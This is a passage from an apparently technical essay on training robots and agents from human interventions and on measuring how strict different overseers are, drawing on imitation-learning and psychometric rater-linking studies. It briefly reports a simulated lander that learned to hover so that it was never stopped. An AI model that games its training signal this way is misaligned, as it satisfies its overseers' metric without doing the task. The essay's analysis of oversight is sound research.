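| | Expert's steps before the car reliably avoided collisions | All steps | Jerkiness of the final steering |
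|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behaviour cloning | not achieved in 1,680 | not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less data than EIL, but its final driving weaved from side to side, as might be expected after learning from abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches that the expert had left alone. The main benefit of learning from the expert's inaction there was smoother driving, not faster learning. In simulation, EIL learned faster than the other methods, including one in which the expert labels every situation the robot visits.

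The researchers also varied the simulated expert's strictness. The expert scored the robot's actions and took over whenever a score exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set at five levels from −1 (strict) to 1 (lenient). The strictest expert took over so often that the robot rarely made mistakes or encountered varied situations, so learning required far more of the expert's time. With an even lower threshold, the expert would drive all the time and the method would become behaviour cloning. The most lenient expert hardly ever intervened, so the robot received almost no corrections or demonstrations. An expert between these extremes taught best, although the ideal threshold in this simulator may not suit other tasks.

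Another experiment used an inconsistent expert, a neural network that decided when to intervene in a racing game but often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. As a result, some bad situations were labelled good and some good ones bad. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, then stopped improving even with more data. Spencer and colleagues expect novice human overseers to have a similar effect. The human driver in their real-car experiment had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger each time, so the good result there may not carry over to less practised people.

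### Why the boundary is arbitrary for only one expert

Spencer and colleagues call the exact value of B irrelevant and set it to 0. B only sets the zero point of the robot's scores, which is as arbitrary as the zero of the badness scale. This is consistent with their finding that the expert's threshold matters, because that threshold is separate from B and determines which actions the expert stops.

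With two experts, only one of the boundaries is arbitrary. Suppose a developer trains EIL on the decisions of Ana, who stops the mild action Y, and Cara, who allows the worse action X. With a single boundary at 0, EIL must score Y above 0 and X at or below 0, so the robot learns that Y is worse than X. The same would happen with any other value of B.

If each overseer has a boundary at their own threshold, −1 for Ana and 2 for Cara, then Y must score above −1 and X must score at or below 2. The true values of 0 for Y and 1 for X satisfy both conditions. The developer could add the same number to both boundaries, but the gap of 3 between them depends on Ana and Cara, so the method needs information about them to set it. With a single shared boundary, no score could fit both overseers' judgments if they disagreed about the same action. Spencer and colleagues left differences between experts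 to future work.

Zhu and colleagues extended EIL with a rule that shows which comparisons remain valid when thresholds vary. In their model, an expert adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold α. If the expert stops one stretch of driving at threshold α₁ and allows another at threshold α₂, and α₁ is at least as high as α₂, then

errors in the stopped stretch > α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ errors in the allowed stretch

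so the stopped stretch is worse. If α₁ is lower than α₂, nothing follows. The same logic applies to two people. If Cara stops one action and Ana allows another, the one that Cara stopped is probably worse.

To use the rule, Zhu and colleagues asked the experts afterwards to rate how late each intervention had been, on a four-level scale from "a minor mistake" to "too late to prevent a crash". In a simulated motorway task, cars trained with these ratings crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for EIL. EIL did badly because late interventions meant that many dangerous moments were counted as approved. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the delay they had asked the experts to aim for, this rate rose to 58%, so the quality of the ratings matters. The advantage over EIL was smaller on a roundabout (24% compared with 30%) and at an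 intersection (40% compared with 44%).

The reports help a robot learn, but they don't measure strictness. Zhu and colleagues give a high α both to an expert who deliberately waits and to one who is distracted. A developer may want to adjust for deliberate leniency but discard a distracted overseer's record, so a log should distinguish the two.

### Two models of when people step in

EIL divides actions into allowed and bad without modelling the overseer's decision. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models that decision using a fixed intervention threshold, δ. If the action the overseer would take exceeds the robot's in value by more than δ, the overseer steps in with probability β, and otherwise with probability 1 − β. A small δ therefore means a strict overseer. With β at 0.95, the overseer misses 5% of the actions beyond the threshold and interrupts 5% of the others. Unlike the S-shaped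 curve, this model makes an overseer as likely to miss a disaster as a fault just beyond the threshold.

The reward is −1 for the step before an intervention and 0 otherwise, like the emergency-stop penalty of Pronovost and colleagues, so inaction counts as approval only in the sense that 0 is better than −1. Luo and colleagues tested whether the timing of interventions is informative by comparing simulated overseers who intervened based on the value gap with others who intervened at random. When a robot hand had to turn a pen, the average success rate was 78% with the value-gap overseers and 35% with the random ones. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded in every test.

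Luo and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the trained robot can fall short of the best possible behaviour. Part of that limit is

δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the robot acts differently from the overseer or from the standard that the overseer judges by, and γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 10δ. A more lenient overseer therefore weakens the guarantee in direct proportion to δ, because the robot can settle into behaviour that is slightly too good to stop. This is a worst case and not a forecast, and it assumes one δ for all the data.

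The probit model in *MILE* replaces the fixed gap with a gradual one. The chance of stepping in is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of intervening and Φ converts the result into a probability with a normal curve. Suppose the person's action is better by 2. With c = 1, the chance of an intervention is 84%, so inaction would be surprising. With c = 3 the chance is 16%, and inaction would mean very little. Korkmaz and Bıyık train the robot to make the whole pattern of interventions and non-interventions likely under this formula. An allowed action therefore makes the robot somewhat more confident, but it isn't a command to repeat the action.

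Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it put a block through a matching hole in a box. Participants intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicted no intervention. The task was short, and participants first watched three runs to learn what the robot could do. People who misjudge what the robot will do next may be harder to predict. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that their model uses only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

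### People often react to a lack of progress

In the *Q-OIL* study, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that all eight participants tended to intervene when progress stalled, and did so on all three tasks. Their best-fitting model predicted an intervention when the robot's estimated prospects had clearly worsened over the previous nine steps.

They tested this model on data that they had not used to fit it.

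| Model | Share of predicted interventions that happened | Share of actual interventions that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the latest action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Recent progress is clearly the better predictor of takeovers, but people still did nothing in more than 80% of the moments when the model based on it predicted one. A single moment of inaction is therefore poor evidence that the robot was doing well. The model also uses one cut-off for all participants, so it can't show which of them were strict.

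The study's set-up may partly explain this finding. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, they would naturally have watched for stalls. However, other studies have found similar results. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that several features of a robot's motion, such as whether it was heading the right way and moving efficiently, predicted the timing of corrections better than a single measure of how good its behaviour was. Many participants did not intervene until near the end of the task.

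The *Q-OIL* data also show that a takeover can be weak evidence about the action it interrupts. By the reference policy's estimate, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. For the participant with the lowest share, nearly half of the corrections replaced an action that was at least as good. The participants weren't necessarily wrong to intervene, since a robot can be stuck even if its latest action is reasonable.

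How long people wait before intervening seems to depend on experience. Jiang and colleagues played everyone the same recordings up to the moment of intervention, so any differences in timing came from the participants. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts. Novices tended to react when the robot stopped or came close to a wall, while experts gave it time to recover. One participant with intermediate experience described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck, because it sometimes freed itself. During that wait, the participant knew the robot was stuck and was not approving of its behavior.

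The experts' patience helped in this study. The robot explored more of the tunnels after their interventions than after the novices', which were no better on average than leaving the robot alone. Experts also placed their instructions better, so patience may not explain the whole advantage. The statistical test treated 108 decisions by 27 people as independent, which makes the difference in timing look more certain than it is.

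### What this means for a threshold on single actions

The threshold formula gives every action a fixed badness. But if people react to a series of events rather than to each one separately, the same action can be acceptable the first time and intolerable the fourth.

Suppose an agent keeps rerunning a failing test without changing anything, and each rerun wastes one unit of effort. Ana steps in when the total exceeds 3 and Cara when it exceeds 8, so Ana stops the fourth rerun and Cara the ninth. An analyst who treats each rerun as a separate action will find that Ana stops 25% of them and Cara 11%. Using the formula, the analyst will then conclude that a rerun falls below both thresholds and that the interventions were due to chance, even though each overseer always stops the agent once the total exceeds her threshold.

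A training method can make a similar mistake. If it marks the last four steps before a takeover as bad, it marks all the reruns in Ana's record as bad. In Cara's record, it marks the first five reruns as good and the last four as bad, although all nine are identical.

The formula still works if b describes a stretch of behaviour, such as the total wasted effort so far, and t describes how much of it the overseer will tolerate. The analyst must then decide how far back overseers look. An overseer who considers only the last five reruns and has a limit of eight would never intervene, and so would look infinitely lenient. For an action such as deleting a live database, a threshold on the single action is still reasonable, because one such action exceeds anyone's limit.

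Defining thresholds on stretches also means we can infer less from inaction. If Cara's shift ends after six reruns without her stepping in, we can infer from the log that her limit is at least 6, but not that she considers six pointless reruns good enough.

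## What a system learns from corrections pooled without adjustment

A developer who trains one system on several overseers' decisions, without adjusting for who made them, still chooses how to settle their disagreements by choosing the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Depending on the objective, the system may learn an average overseer's standard, learn the strictest overseer's standard, or treat every disputed action as a tie.

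Chatbot developers often show raters two answers, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways that the model's inputs don't record, the standard training objective ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

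Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A above B and B above C, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in only 40% but beats C every time, for an average of 70%. The model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to either of the others. If the developer had left C out, A would have ranked first. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

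Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that least-squares regression on numerical ratings would learn the average rating instead, so the rule depends on the objective. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every objective for learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer intended one.

One advantage of comparisons over interventions is that a difference in strictness alone doesn't change the answers. Ana and Cara would both call X worse than Y, even though their strictness affects when they stop the agent.

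### One disagreement under three objectives

The same kind of analysis works for interventions. The three results below are deductions from published objectives, not reported experiments. The papers that introduced those objectives did not train a system on corrections pooled from overseers with different thresholds.

Suppose some overseers always stop a certain action, the rest always allow it, and everyone watches equally often.

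| Share of overseers who stop the action | Predicted chance of a stop, in a model of interventions | Score in Expert Intervention Learning | Result of training only to avoid stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | at or below the boundary | permitted |
| 1% | 1% | on the boundary | avoided |
| 50% | 50% | on the boundary | avoided |
| 99% | 99% | on the boundary | avoided |
| 100% | 100% | at or above the boundary | avoided |

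The last column assumes that the system has some alternative that nobody stops.

### A model that predicts interventions learns the average overseer

Developers usually train such a model with cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If overseers stop an action a share q of the time and the model predicts p, the average penalty is

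−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q. If Ana, Ben and Cara watch action Y equally often, the model will predict a 45% chance of a stop, although Ana stops it 73% of the time and Cara 12%. The average is weighted by how many decisions each person makes, so if Ana makes 80% of them and the others make 10% each, the prediction rises to 65%.

For a larger group, the effect has a simple formula in the probit version of the threshold model. Suppose each overseer perceives badness with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and that thresholds are normally distributed around m with standard deviation s. An overseer stops an action when b plus the error exceeds that overseer's threshold. Across the whole pool, the error and the spread of thresholds are two independent sources of variation, so their variances add up to 1 + s². The pooled chance of a stop is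 therefore

Φ((b − m) / √(1 + s²))

With s = 1, the slope falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71, of each individual overseer's slope. An overseer with the average threshold stops an action one unit above that threshold 84% of the time, but overseers across the pool stop it only 76% of the time. An analyst who sees only the pooled curve will conclude that overseers are worse at telling actions apart than they are.

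In the extreme case, every overseer applies a sharp cut-off without error. If their cut-offs have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled curve is identical to that of one overseer whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the log doesn't record who made each correction, there is no way to tell whether it came from a panel of perfectly consistent overseers or from one erratic person.

This could distort what a robot learns from Korkmaz and Bıyık's probit method, which trains the robot through a model of when people intervene. They set the cost of intervening, c, and the width of the normal curve by hand for each task, not for each person. If a developer chose values that suited a typical person and then pooled several people's data, the model could match the flatter pooled curve only by shrinking the differences in value between the person's actions and the robot's. A mistake 2 units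 beyond the average threshold would appear only 1.4 units beyond it, so the robot would underestimate how bad its worst mistakes are. The problem didn't arise in their user study, where each participant rated a robot trained on their own interventions.

Grouping similar overseers reduces the averaging but doesn't remove it. Guo and colleagues trained one general model of when people interrupt a web agent, and others adapted to particular styles of working with it. The styles depend on how often and how late people step in, how much of the task they do themselves and whether they hand control back, so two people with the same style can still have different thresholds. They also left out the hands-off users, which makes the average overseer stricter. In the invented example, leaving out Cara would raise the predicted chance of a stop on Y from 45% to 62%.

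Testing learning algorithms with an average overseer can also mislead a developer. Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated an overseer with one set of parameters for all participants and tasks, and algorithms ranked the same with it as with real people. The rankings changed with other simulated overseers. HG-DAgger, which copies what people do during takeovers, did well when the simulated overseer reacted to the quality of single actions. Another method, HIL, did better when interventions came at random. These simulations varied what triggers an intervention, so they don't show whether the same algorithm would do best with a mixed group of strict and lenient people as with their average.

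### Expert Intervention Learning puts disputed actions on the boundary

Expert Intervention Learning penalises an allowed action for scoring above a boundary B and a stopped action for scoring below it, in proportion to the distance. Let x be an action's score minus B, and let q be the share of its appearances that carry the label "bad". The average penalty is

(1 − q)x if x is above 0, and −qx if x is below 0

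Both expressions are positive whenever q lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the penalty is smallest at x = 0, where it is zero. If overseers stop an action 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.1 for a score one unit above B and 0.9 for a score one unit below it, but the best score is still exactly B. An action that 1% of overseers stop therefore gets the same score as one that 99% stop. The robot picks the action with the lowest score, so it has no reason to prefer either one.

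Spencer and colleagues began with an objective that would have settled such disputes by majority. It counted one error for each allowed action scored above the boundary, B, and one for each stopped action scored at or below it. If overseers stop an action 90 times in 100, scoring it above B produces 10 errors and scoring it below B produces 90, so the action belongs above. An error count is hard to optimise, so they replaced it with penalties that grow with distance from B. This standard step in machine learning does little harm when one consistent expert supplies all the labels, but with several experts it turns a majority vote into a tie.

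A small change would restore the majority rule. If allowed actions had to score at least 1 below B and stopped actions at least 1 above it, the average penalty between those two points would be

1 + (1 − 2q)x

This falls as x rises whenever q is more than one half, so the best score for an action that most overseers stop would be 1 above the boundary. A developer could add such a margin for purely technical reasons and not notice that it changes how the system treats a minority of overseers.

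The deduction assumes that training can set each action's score separately. In the real-car experiments, the score was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Changing one action's score therefore changes the scores of others, and a disputed action can end up off the boundary.

One of their experiments shows the kind of trouble that ties would cause. With the inconsistent neural network as the expert, the objective had no single best solution, and what the car learned depended heavily on its starting weights. The disagreement was within one expert, but disagreement between several would affect the objective in the same way.

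### Training only to avoid stops gives the strictest overseer a veto

In RLIF, Luo and colleagues' method, the system receives −1 for a step that leads to an intervention and 0 otherwise. With several overseers, the chance of losing a point is the average of their individual chances of stopping the action, weighted by how often each one watches. This average is zero only if every overseer's chance is zero, so any behaviour that no overseer ever stops is optimal. If the overseers share one scale and have sharp cut-offs, such behaviour must satisfy the strictest of them.

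In principle, it doesn't matter how rarely that person is on duty. If Ana covers one shift in a hundred, Ana's stops still reduce the system's reward, and the system loses nothing by avoiding them because the objective contains no reward for finishing the task. In practice, a rare overseer's stops take longer to have an effect, since the system has to encounter them first. RLIF also keeps all its earlier data, so Ana's stops would go on shaping the system after Ana had left.

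Real overseers occasionally stop even mild actions, so the intervention rate can't reach zero. The system instead lowers the average rate across overseers, and Ana's influence grows as the system's behaviour improves. If Ana, Ben and Cara watch equally often, Ana makes 35% of the stops on an action with a badness of 4, where nearly everyone intervenes, and 69% on an action with a badness of −3. Once the serious faults have gone, most of the remaining penalty reflects what Ana alone dislikes.

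When overseers dislike different things, the system has to satisfy all their objections at once. If each of Pathak and Krishna's simulated users stopped the robot whenever it headed for the other user's gap in the wall, the robot could avoid being stopped only by never going through either gap. Luo and colleagues' guarantee for RLIF assumes that the overseer would never stop their own way of doing the task. A group may not meet this assumption, because Ana might stop behaviour that Cara demonstrates.

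This rule also rewards overseers for being strict. An overseer who wants the system to follow their own standard can achieve this by intervening early, even if everyone else is content. Siththaranjan and colleagues note a similar incentive in learning from comparisons, where raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

### The behaviours that nobody stops

A system that satisfies every overseer may still do nothing useful. Pronovost and colleagues used occupancy measures to analyse why. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

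The expected number of stops is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so the policies with the fewest expected stops make up one face of the solid. That face may be a single corner or a large region. If some policy avoids all stops, the face contains every policy that does. Such a policy must avoid the actions that overseers stop and any action that could lead to a situation where a stop is unavoidable.

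The size of the face depends on the overseer. If the overseer stops every departure from the best policy, the face contains only that policy. If the overseer stops only one particular mistake, the face contains nearly everything else, including policies that never finish the task. Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative when all the policies on the face perform the task about equally well. They prove that if the face contains more than one occupancy measure, no fixed way of choosing among them is best for every task.

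This gives leniency a different drawback in a pool of overseers. If the overseers have sharp cut-offs on a shared scale, the behaviours that nobody stops are those that Ana, the strictest, never stops. Removing Ana would enlarge that set and leave more of the task unspecified, but keeping Ana in the pool imposes Ana's standard on everyone.

The lander that stayed away from the ground is an example of a large face, since hovering avoided stops just as well as landing gently. RLIF gave the system no reason to prefer landing, and the system's behaviour varied widely between training runs. The intervention rate alone would not reveal this failure, because it would be perfect even if the lander never landed.

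### How a prior policy helps

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, which a developer might obtain by training on demonstrations. RIFT penalises stops and adds a smaller penalty, with weight ω, for departing from the prior. As ω approaches zero, RIFT selects the policy closest to the prior among those that nobody stops.

Suppose a system chooses once among three actions, which its prior policy takes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and overseers always stop the first. RLIF, which in this analysis favours randomness among acceptable actions, would take the other two equally often. RIFT would keep their original ratio, taking them 75% and 25% of the time, and so would preserve any useful knowledge of the task that the prior contains.

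The researchers tested both methods on a simulated lander, a running robot and a walking robot. The overseer stopped the system when its action's expected future reward was below the best action's by more than a threshold. The lander's thresholds were 5 (lenient), 3 and 1 (strict). RLIF worked well with strict overseers but got worse as they became more lenient. RIFT improved on the prior across the range of thresholds, and its advantage was greatest when overseers were lenient and the prior was good.

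RIFT also tolerated unreliable overseers. When stops came 32 steps late, it landed successfully in 99% of tests, compared with 1% for RLIF. When the overseer missed 98% of the moments when it should have stopped the run, RIFT succeeded in 98% of tests and RLIF in 34%. False alarms did more damage, because each one ended the run and left no record of what would have happened next. When even a good landing had a 99% chance of a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

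The prior has to contain information that the stops do not. Pronovost and colleagues built a prior by training a policy only to avoid being stopped. It landed about half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. With RIFT, the lander also crashed in some tests where the overseer watched only its horizontal position, because none of those stops were about hitting the ground.

Under RIFT, the strictest overseer still has a veto, although a larger ω weakens it. For a single choice, RIFT multiplies the prior probability of each action by exp(−stop rate/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that in the example above, only Ana objects to the first action, and the pooled stop rate is 1%. With ω at 0.001, the multiplier is exp(−10), and the system practically never takes that action. With ω at 0.01, the multiplier is 0.37, and the system still takes the action 36% of the time.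 Pronovost and colleagues used both values, in different simulations, and found that performance with one overseer was similar over a wide range of ω. With several overseers, ω would also determine how much a lone objection counts, so choosing it would affect whose standard the system follows as well as how efficiently it trains.

All the overseers in these experiments were simulated. Most judged each action against an optimal policy, and others followed fixed rules about speed or position. Pronovost and colleagues explain that it is hard to control exactly when people intervene. Their mathematical results don't depend on who the overseer is, but the success rates may not carry over to people, who often intervene when progress stalls.

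### A change of staff can look like progress

Pooled intervention rates also mislead developers who use them to track a system over time. Suppose Cara replaces Ana while an agent keeps doing action Y, which has a badness of 0. The intervention rate on Y falls from 73% to 12%, although the agent hasn't changed. Badness would have to rise by 3 units before Cara intervened as often as Ana did.

This can also happen when the same overseers stay but cover different shares of the shifts. If Ana covers 50% of the shifts, Ben 30% and Cara 20%, overseers stop Y 54% of the time. If Ana and Cara swap shares, the rate drops to 36%. A developer who then retrains the agent on the new data would also teach it that Y carries a smaller penalty, because the average reward for Y is −0.73 under Ana and only −0.12 under Cara.

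In the simulations of Luo and colleagues, the intervention rate fell and the success rate rose while the simulated overseer's rule stayed the same, so the fall reflects improvement. Records from real users are rarely enough to establish that a fall reflects improvement. For example, Anthropic reports that the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suggests that this is one reason the longest stretches of uninterrupted work became shorter.

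Anthropic reports that new users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. At those rates, if new users' share of turns rose from 40% to 70%, the overall interruption rate would fall from 7.4% to 6.2%, even if the agent and every user behaved as before. A manager could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in the agent.

In the robotics study by Jiang and colleagues, differences in expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in when operators intervened, after setting aside the effects of the scenario. A company that trains a robot with novices and later hands supervision to experts should therefore expect the timing of interventions to change, even if the robot stays the same.

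Keeping the same overseer removes this problem. Teegavarapu and colleagues had one person supervise training in their single-arm robot experiments, so a change of overseer can't explain why their new method needed almost 30% less human effort. That person's threshold could still have drifted, but the researchers also measured how often the trained robots succeeded, which is a more direct test of improvement.

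Success rates also depend on the overseer, because a strict one rescues more runs. If Ana takes over early and the robot then finishes the task, a careless developer will record the run as the robot's success. *Physical AI* recommends counting any run with an intervention as assisted, even if the robot finishes alone. Even then, the share of unassisted successes will be lower under Ana than under Cara, who gives the robot more time to recover. To compare two versions fairly, a developer has to test both without human help or have the same overseers judge both.

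## Making overseers comparable

Suppose one team supervises an agent by day and another by night, and the two teams never judge the same case. The day team stops 20% of actions and the night team stops 40%. In log-odds, these rates are −1.39 and −0.41, about 1 unit apart. If all actions within a shift are equally bad, the night team's thresholds may be 1 unit lower, the agent's actions at night may be 1 unit worse, or each may account for half the difference.

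The log can't show which explanation is right, because the chance of a stop depends only on the gap between badness and threshold. If an analyst adds a constant k to every night-time badness and every night-time threshold,

(b + k) − (t + k) = b − t

so none of the predicted percentages change. Each team has its own scale, and nothing in the data ties the two zero points together.

Software can hide this problem by setting each team's average threshold to zero and printing all the thresholds in one column. Doing so amounts to assuming that the teams are equally strict, and therefore that the agent behaves worse at night.

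Educational testers face the same problem when two groups of students take different exams. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) lists several ways to solve it through data collection. The same people can take both exams, people can be randomly assigned to one exam or the other, or both groups can answer a shared set of anchor questions in addition to their own exams. Each of these methods has a counterpart for overseers.

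### Shared cases

Suppose Ana and Cara both judge a series of actions, and consider only the actions that exactly one of them stops. The odds that Ana is the one who stops such an action are

exp(b − t(Ana)) / exp(b − t(Cara)) = exp(t(Cara) − t(Ana))

When only one of two overseers stops an action, the action's badness cancels out of the comparison, so an analyst can measure the gap between their thresholds without knowing how bad the action was. If Ana's threshold is −1 and Cara's is 2, Ana should account for about 95% of the stops that only one of them makes.

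Actions that Ana and Cara treat alike carry no information about the gap between their thresholds. They disagree on about 68 in 100 actions like X or Y, but on only 12 in 100 actions with a badness of 4, because both stop most of those.

Overseers can also be linked indirectly. If Ben shares some cases with Ana and others with Cara, an analyst can compare Ana with Cara through Ben. In the TestDaF sitting with 18 raters, Rater 06 provided this link by marking two essays from the pile of each of the other 17 raters. According to the Council of Europe chapter, without Rater 06 the others would have formed three separate groups, of seven, eight and two raters, and nobody could have compared severity across the groups. Indirect linking works only if the linking person's standards stay the same. The chapter cites Linacre's suggestion to treat a retrained rater as two raters, one before the retraining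 and one after.

Linked overseers can still be hard to compare precisely. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 people each rated four pieces of music. Each rater shared two pieces with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last shared two with the first, forming a ring. Suppose the estimated gap between two neighbours has a standard error of 0.5 units. The error grows with the square root of the number of links, so in an open chain, the gap between the first and last raters would have a standard error of about 5 units. Closing the ring reduces the largest standard error to about 2.5. If everyone instead had an equally good link to one common judge, any two people would be only two links apart, with a standard error of about 0.7.

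### How much overlap is enough

If most cases get only one rating, the best use of extra ratings is to have every overseer judge the same small set of cases. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found that this gave the smallest standard errors, though the errors were still larger than when two raters scored every case. When two raters scored every case, it made little difference whether a rater shared many cases with two colleagues or one case with each of many colleagues.

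*Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* (Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) also recommends a common set, which should be large and include responses from the whole range of scores. In that study, scores from automated scoring engines did not link the human raters adequately, and two human ratings per response linked them better than one human rating and one automated score. Newer AI raters may do better, but a developer should check this before relying on one to judge every case and serve as the common judge.

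Studies disagree about which shared cases best link overseers' scores. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000), every rater in a session of a spoken English test scored six benchmark recordings. Every set of benchmarks tested was enough to put the raters on one scale, but recordings of the best speakers gave the most stable links and recordings of the weakest speakers gave the least stable. For stop-or-allow decisions, the most useful cases are those on which overseers disagree. A developer rarely knows in advance which cases those will be, so it is safer to include a wide range.

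The number of links needed also depends on how sparse the data are. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated pairs of exams taken by different groups whose average ability differed by half a standard deviation. He varied how many raters and tasks each pair shared.

| Examinees | Raters | Share of possible ratings missing | Common raters plus common tasks needed |
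|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0% | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 80% | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 90% | about 12 |

Uto counted a link as accurate if the error was about as small as it would have been for two exams with no real differences. That standard loosens as data become sparser, allowing an error of about 0.14 log-odds with complete data but about 0.4 with 90% missing. Twelve links can therefore be enough to make linking a minor source of error, even though the estimates remain rough.

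Sparse links affect estimates of raters more than estimates of the people they rate. In simulations from *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018), the size of the linking set hardly affected estimates for examinees and tasks but had more effect on those for raters. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) examined group anchoring, in which an analyst who has no links assumes that separate groups have the same average. It used simulations and 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musical performances. Group anchoring estimated the students' achievement about as well as partial links did, but its estimates of the raters were less stable. A design that is good enough to rank agents may therefore be too weak to measure how strict their overseers are.

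Adjusting for strictness can make scores worse if the links are weak. *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs on Results from Many-Facets-Rasch Model Analyses* (McEwen, 2018) compared sparse designs with one in which every rater scored every essay. Many of the raw averages were closer to the full design's results than the adjusted averages were, particularly when there were few links. An analyst can check for this by leaving out part of the linking set and seeing how much the adjusted scores change.

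Links between the systems under evaluation matter too. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, plus overlap between the raters' workloads. They tried to add a term for each summary-writing model to their analysis of the OpenAI ratings but couldn't estimate it because of identification problems, so they fitted the many-facet model separately to each system's summaries. Separate fits have separate zero points, so their ranking of the systems depends on the raters being much the same in each fit. This is plausible because most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they were given.

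### Random assignment

If the day and night teams can't judge the same cases, a developer can put the cases in a queue and assign them to the teams at random. Both teams then see equally bad actions on average, so a large difference in stopping rates must come from the overseers. The studies of radiologists and bail judges relied on near-random assignment for the same reason.

A queue works for permission requests that can wait, but not for a robot that needs supervision at 3 a.m. For live work, a developer can randomise which overseer covers which shift and compare overseers who worked the same kind of shift. An overseer may be stricter when tired, so their daytime record may not predict their threshold at night.

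Random assignment balances the cases only on average. If badness has a standard deviation of 2 and each team gets 100 cases, the average badness of the two sets typically differs by about 0.3 units. When badness varies, the raw difference in log-odds also understates the difference in thresholds, because both teams stop nearly all very bad cases and almost no very mild ones. With a standard deviation of 2, stopping rates of 20% and 40% imply thresholds about 1.5 units apart, compared with 1 unit when all cases are equally bad. These figures assume equal slopes, because random assignment alone does not separate strictness from skill.

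### Anchor cases

An anchor case is a case that every overseer judges and for which the developer already has an agreed verdict. Ordinary shared cases show only which overseers are stricter than others. If experts have also placed the anchor cases on the badness scale, an analyst can compare each overseer with that agreed standard. Suppose the day and night teams each judge the same 100 anchor cases and each stop 30 of them. The teams are then about equally strict, so if the night team stops more of the agent's actions in ordinary work, the agent's night-time actions are probably worse.

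An expert panel's verdict needs to be more than "stop" or "allow", because "stop" shows only that the action lies above the panel's own threshold. Sachdeva and Boudol had much finer information. Their anchors were 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from humans, then estimated how severe the AI models were on that scale. A developer who uses this method can add new overseers without changing the estimates for the others.

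Relying on a single anchor is risky. When Sachdeva and Boudol compared a scale built only from AI ratings with the human one, they aligned the two at the question about sentiment. If AI models interpret that question differently from humans, every other question's position shifts by the same amount, though the spacing between questions is unaffected.

Anchors also have to resemble the cases that overseers normally judge. If all the anchors are database commands, they measure only how strict overseers are about database commands. Matching the range of scores may matter less. In *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks*, Wind and Jones (2018) simulated teacher evaluations and found that estimates were about equally precise whether or not principals used the same range of the scale for anchors as for everyday ratings. But even a precise estimate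 may not reflect how strict an overseer is on everyday cases if the anchors are a different kind of case.

Overseers may also change between rounds of anchors. When Uto let about half of the common raters and tasks drift slightly, accurate linking required one or two more of them. An overseer who recognises a planted case may also watch it more carefully than usual, and their record on the anchors will then be a poor guide to their everyday work.

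### Replaying recordings to several overseers

Live oversight makes sharing cases difficult because a takeover changes what happens next. If Ana stops an agent at its fourth step, nobody sees what its fifth would have been. Cara, who would have waited until the ninth, can't judge the same run. Even if both start with identical agents in identical situations, their cases are comparable only up to the first intervention.

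Recordings can solve this if they come from runs that nobody interrupted, for instance in a simulator or a copy of the live system. Each overseer watches the same recording and presses a button when they would have stepped in. The recording then stops for that person, so they can't use the ending to reconsider. A recording of a run that Ana stopped is much less useful, because if Cara watches it to the end without pressing the button, an analyst learns only that her limit lies beyond that point.

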